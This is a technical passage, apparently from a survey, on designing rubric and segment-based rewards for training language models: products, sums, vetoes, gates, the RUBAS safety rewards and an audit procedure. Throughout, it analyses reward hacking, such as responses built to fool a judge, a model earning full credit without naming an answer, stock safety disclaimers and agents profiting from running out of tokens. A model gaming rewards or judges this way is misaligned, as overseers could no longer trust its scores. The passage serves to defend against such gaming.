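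If the segment scores are probabilities, they can be combined by adding their logarithms. This sum ranks outputs exactly as the product does, so it also favors short outputs. But it gives more reward for fixing one of several severe faults. Raising a paragraph from 0.05 to 0.95 adds 2.94 to the sum whatever the other paragraphs score, whereas the product hardly rises if another severe fault remains.

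### Vetoes in rubric rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) tells a language model to sort the criteria it writes into essential, important, optional and pitfall items, and explains that omitting an essential item "invalidates the response". A weighted sum does not enforce this, because the response can make up the lost points on other items.

*CARE* (2026) adds an explicit veto. It multiplies the ordinary rubric reward r by the verdicts v₁ to vₘ on special criteria that describe ways of gaming the reward:

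R = r × v₁ × … × vₘ

Each verdict is 1 if the response avoids the behaviour and 0 if not, so one violation removes the whole reward. According to the paper, this makes gaming "categorically unprofitable", but that holds only for behaviour that a criterion describes and the judge detects.

In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, the reward is a weighted average of a final-answer score and a rubric score. Ordinary criteria earn partial credit. A confirmed pitfall, a failure the rubric describes in advance, cancels both parts of the reward, so a correct answer cannot make up for it.

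### The gate in Robust Rubric Rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, by researchers at Huawei, also concerns questions about images. Its rubrics have about three criteria per question, each either essential or additional. The reward is the weighted sum of the scores, but it becomes zero in any of these cases:

- An essential criterion scores below 0.5.
- Two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1.
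- The response repeats itself in a loop, mixes languages or exceeds the length limit.

Additional criteria can therefore raise the reward only after the essential ones are nearly perfect.

Before applying the gate, the method stretches the scores on each criterion within a group of eight responses, so that small differences count. If all the responses pass a criterion, the lowest score becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1. For example, scores of 0.91, 0.97 and 0.99 would become 0.5, 0.875 and 1. A response that originally scored 0.97 on two essential criteria would therefore count as only partly satisfying both, and its reward would be zero. The same response would get full credit in a group where no other response scored higher and some scored lower.

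The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on each of three datasets, using either the method or a reward for correct final answers alone. The method's average scores on 15 benchmarks were 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 for the answer-only reward. The model scored 73.5 before this training. For both methods, they reported the checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks.

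The gains are weak evidence about the gate itself, because the rubrics, the stretching and the gate all changed together. The only ablation tests part of the judging process. Where possible, the judge extracts an answer from the response and a program compares it with a hidden target. Removing the program hardly changed accuracy on ordinary responses, but it raised the rate of undeserved credit from 11.5% to 15.1% for responses that gave no final answer, and from 18.0% to 21.2% for responses designed to fool the judge. Under a gate, a response that gets undeserved credit on an essential criterion can receive the entire reward.

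### Strict criteria in RUBAS

The strict criteria in *RUBAS*, the safety method for tool-using agents, have a narrower effect. Loye and colleagues score each of four areas from −1 to 1. Violating a strict criterion gives that criterion's area a penalty score, but the reward is still the weighted average of all four areas.

On harmful tasks, the weights are 3 for the choice of tools, 0.5 for tool inputs and 2.5 for the response. Suppose the penalty score is −1 and everything else is perfect. A strict violation in the choice of tools then lowers the reward from 1 to 0, the middle of the scale, while one in the tool inputs lowers it only to 0.83. A harmful tool input, such as a leaked password, would therefore lower the reward very little, even though the criterion is strict.

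Loye and colleagues removed one area at a time and retrained Qwen3-8B. The safety score is 100 minus the average risk score.

| Area removed | Safety score | Ordinary tool use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 79.5 |
| Safe responses | 72.1 | almost unchanged |
| Safe choice of tools | 78.4 | almost unchanged |
| Safe tool inputs | 90.3 | 75.7 |
| Helpfulness | slightly higher | 77.4 |

The areas clearly do different work, but no run removed the strict criteria alone.

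One baseline is a much harsher rule that multiplies yes-or-no checks. On a harmful task, the agent earns 1 only if it finishes its reply, refuses and calls no tools. This rule reduced the average risk of Qwen3-8B to 24.2%, compared with 15.9% for RUBAS. Training GLM-4.7-Flash with the rule cut its score for ordinary tool use from 68.4% to zero, and two further training seeds also failed. RUBAS instead raised that score to 71.0% and lowered the model's risk from 37.1% to 28.2%. But training the same model on a single safe-or-unsafe verdict failed too, so the multiplication may not be the cause.

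RUBAS also gives unfinished attempts a fixed reward of −0.5, while a finished attempt can score −1 or less. An agent heading for a score below −0.5 would therefore get a higher reward by running out of tokens, though Loye and colleagues do not report this behaviour.

### What a veto costs in training

A group in which every response scores zero gives GRPO no learning signal. If each response passes the veto with probability p, all responses in a group of eight fail with probability (1 − p)⁸. This is 0.4% for p = 0.5, 43% for p = 0.1 and 92% for p = 0.01. p falls quickly as more criteria are required. With five independent essential criteria, each met 60% of the time, only 8% of responses pass and 52% of groups provide no signal.

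When exactly one response in eight passes, its advantage is √7, or about 2.6, whether its reward is 0.3 or 0.9. The policy then copies everything about that response, including its weaknesses.

A developer could subtract a fixed penalty for a severe fault instead of setting the reward to zero. But if all eight medical guides contain a dangerous dose, they all lose the same amount, and training favours the best-written dangerous guide. The gate (E + gX)/2 is a better compromise here because E still ranks the guides by their essential paragraphs when every gate is closed.

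False alarms also do more damage under a veto. If the scorer wrongly gives one of Guide A's paragraphs 0.05, the mean falls by 0.02, while a veto cuts the guide's score from 0.90 to 0. At a false alarm rate of 1% per paragraph, a veto wrongly rejects about a third of sound 40-paragraph guides, and the policy may learn to avoid subjects that often set off the scorer. Requiring a second, independent check to confirm each alarm would reduce that share to 0.4%. However, if each check catches 90% of real faults, the two together catch only 81%.

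### Work that just clears the threshold

A threshold rewards a policy for reaching it but adds nothing for exceeding it. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* points out that a policy can satisfy some safety criteria with a standard disclaimer, without any real reasoning about safety. In the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, criteria asking for safety statements had 8.4% of the weight. If a developer turned such a criterion into a gate, the disclaimer could make the entire reward available.

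The Huawei researchers give an example of how little a response may need to pass. A model was asked which book in a price list was cheapest. Its response listed the prices and added meaningless integrals, but never named a book. A language-model judge gave the response full credit because it mentioned the correct book's price. The program gave it zero because it could not extract an answer.

Developers can replace the sudden jump with a smooth gate. *Grounding the Score* multiplies the reward of each step that relies on the image by

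α = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(q − 0.5)))

where q measures how well the solution's claims about the image match facts that another model extracted from it. At q = 0.8, the step keeps 95% of its reward, and at q = 0.2 only 5%. Because step rewards run from −1 to 1, a low q moves bad steps towards zero as well as good ones. A wrong step at −0.9 rises to about −0.04, so this gate reduces confidence and does not act as a veto.

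The paper compares five ways of combining the gated step rewards to choose the best of eight solutions. The table gives average accuracy for two sizes of the InternVL2.5 policy.

| Rule | 8 billion parameters | 26 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One solution, no selection | 32.8% | 37.2% |
| Geometric mean | 41.7% | 46.8% |
| Position of the first wrong step | 41.3% | 46.3% |
| Share of correct steps | 41.0% | 45.8% |
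| Runs of consecutive correct steps | 40.7% | 45.4% |
| Mean with more weight on later steps | 39.5% | 44.0% |

The gate shrinks rewards but never changes their sign, so it cannot affect a rule based only on finding the first negative step. That rule came within half a point of the geometric mean, which suggests that the gate added little to the selection here.

### When a product and a sum are the same rule

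In October 2026, Shang and colleagues compared a product with a weighted sum for judging the actions of computer-use agents. A critic gives each action a score a, and gives the subgoal that the action belongs to a score g. Both scores take one of six values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The reward for the action is

a × (ε + (1 − ε)g)

where ε is a floor that stops a low subgoal score from erasing all credit for a good action.

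CUARewardBench contains actions that people have labeled good or bad. The plain product (ε = 0) agreed with those labels 80.9% of the time when actions needed a reward of 0.5 to count as good. The equally weighted sum had the same agreement, and the same results on the other four reported measures, after the researchers raised its threshold to 0.8, the value that worked best on this benchmark.

The product and the sum match because, with these thresholds, they accept the same pairs of scores. On this six-point scale, a × g reaches 0.5 exactly when (a + g)/2 reaches 0.8, which happens when both scores are at least 0.8 or when one is 1 and the other is 0.6. A floor of ε = 0.1 admits one more pair, an action at 0.8 within a subgoal at 0.6, and agreement rises to 81.2%.

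Reinforcement learning uses the reward itself, without a threshold, so the two rules can still teach different behaviour. A perfectly executed action towards a useless subgoal gets 0 from the product, 0.1 from the floored product and 0.5 from the sum. Shang and colleagues trained their agent only with the floored product. The agent's success rate averaged 34.5% over three evaluations, compared with 30.4% when trained on outcomes alone, but the standard deviations were above five percentage points.

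### An audit before training

A developer can find many of these weaknesses before training by editing a few outputs, scoring them again and recording how the reward moves:

1. Insert one severe fault, first in an essential segment and then in an optional one. The reward should fall sharply both times.
2. Add easy text that the task does not need. The reward should not rise.
3. Delete a necessary segment. The reward should fall.
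4. Split good segments, and merge a faulty segment with good neighbours. The reward should stay the same.

Scoring the unedited output several times shows how much of a change could be noise. For GRPO, the developer should also divide each change by the typical standard deviation of rewards within a group, since a change of 0.02 is large if the rewards in a group differ by only 0.01. Running the rule on ordinary groups of outputs shows how often all the rewards are equal and how often a veto rejects a good output.

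Suppose a guide has 10 essential paragraphs and 30 optional ones. All score 0.90 except one essential paragraph on a difficult subject, which scores 0.70. The gated rule is again (E + gX)/2, and a missing essential paragraph counts as zero. Pieces of a split paragraph keep its score, and a merged paragraph gets the average score of its parts.

| Edit | Mean | Minimum | Gated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
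| None | 0.895 | 0.700 | 0.890 |
| Dose paragraph (essential) becomes dangerous, at 0.05 | 0.874 | 0.050 | 0.398 |
| Optional paragraph becomes dangerous, at 0.05 | 0.874 | 0.050 | 0.876 |
| 60 optional paragraphs added, at 0.95 | 0.928 | 0.700 | 0.907 |
| Difficult essential paragraph deleted | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.405 |
| Dangerous dose, each optional paragraph split into five | 0.893 | 0.050 | 0.398 |
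| Dangerous dose merged with three optional paragraphs | 0.889 | 0.688 | 0.879 |

The mean and the minimum have their usual weaknesses. Splitting the optional paragraphs restores almost all of the small amount the mean had lost, and deleting the difficult paragraph raises the minimum by 0.20. The gated rule penalises that deletion heavily because it has a list of what the guide must contain. But it barely lowers the score for danger in an optional paragraph, and it still raises the score slightly for padding.

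Adding a veto to the gated rule for any paragraph that scores below 0.2 reduces the reward to zero wherever the dangerous content appears, and capping each paragraph's score at 0.90 removes the gain from padding. Neither change helps with the merged paragraph, because its score of 0.69 passes both the gate and the veto. To catch it, the developer could either cut the text at boundaries the policy does not control or instruct the judge to score each paragraph by its most dangerous sentence, and then run the same edits again.
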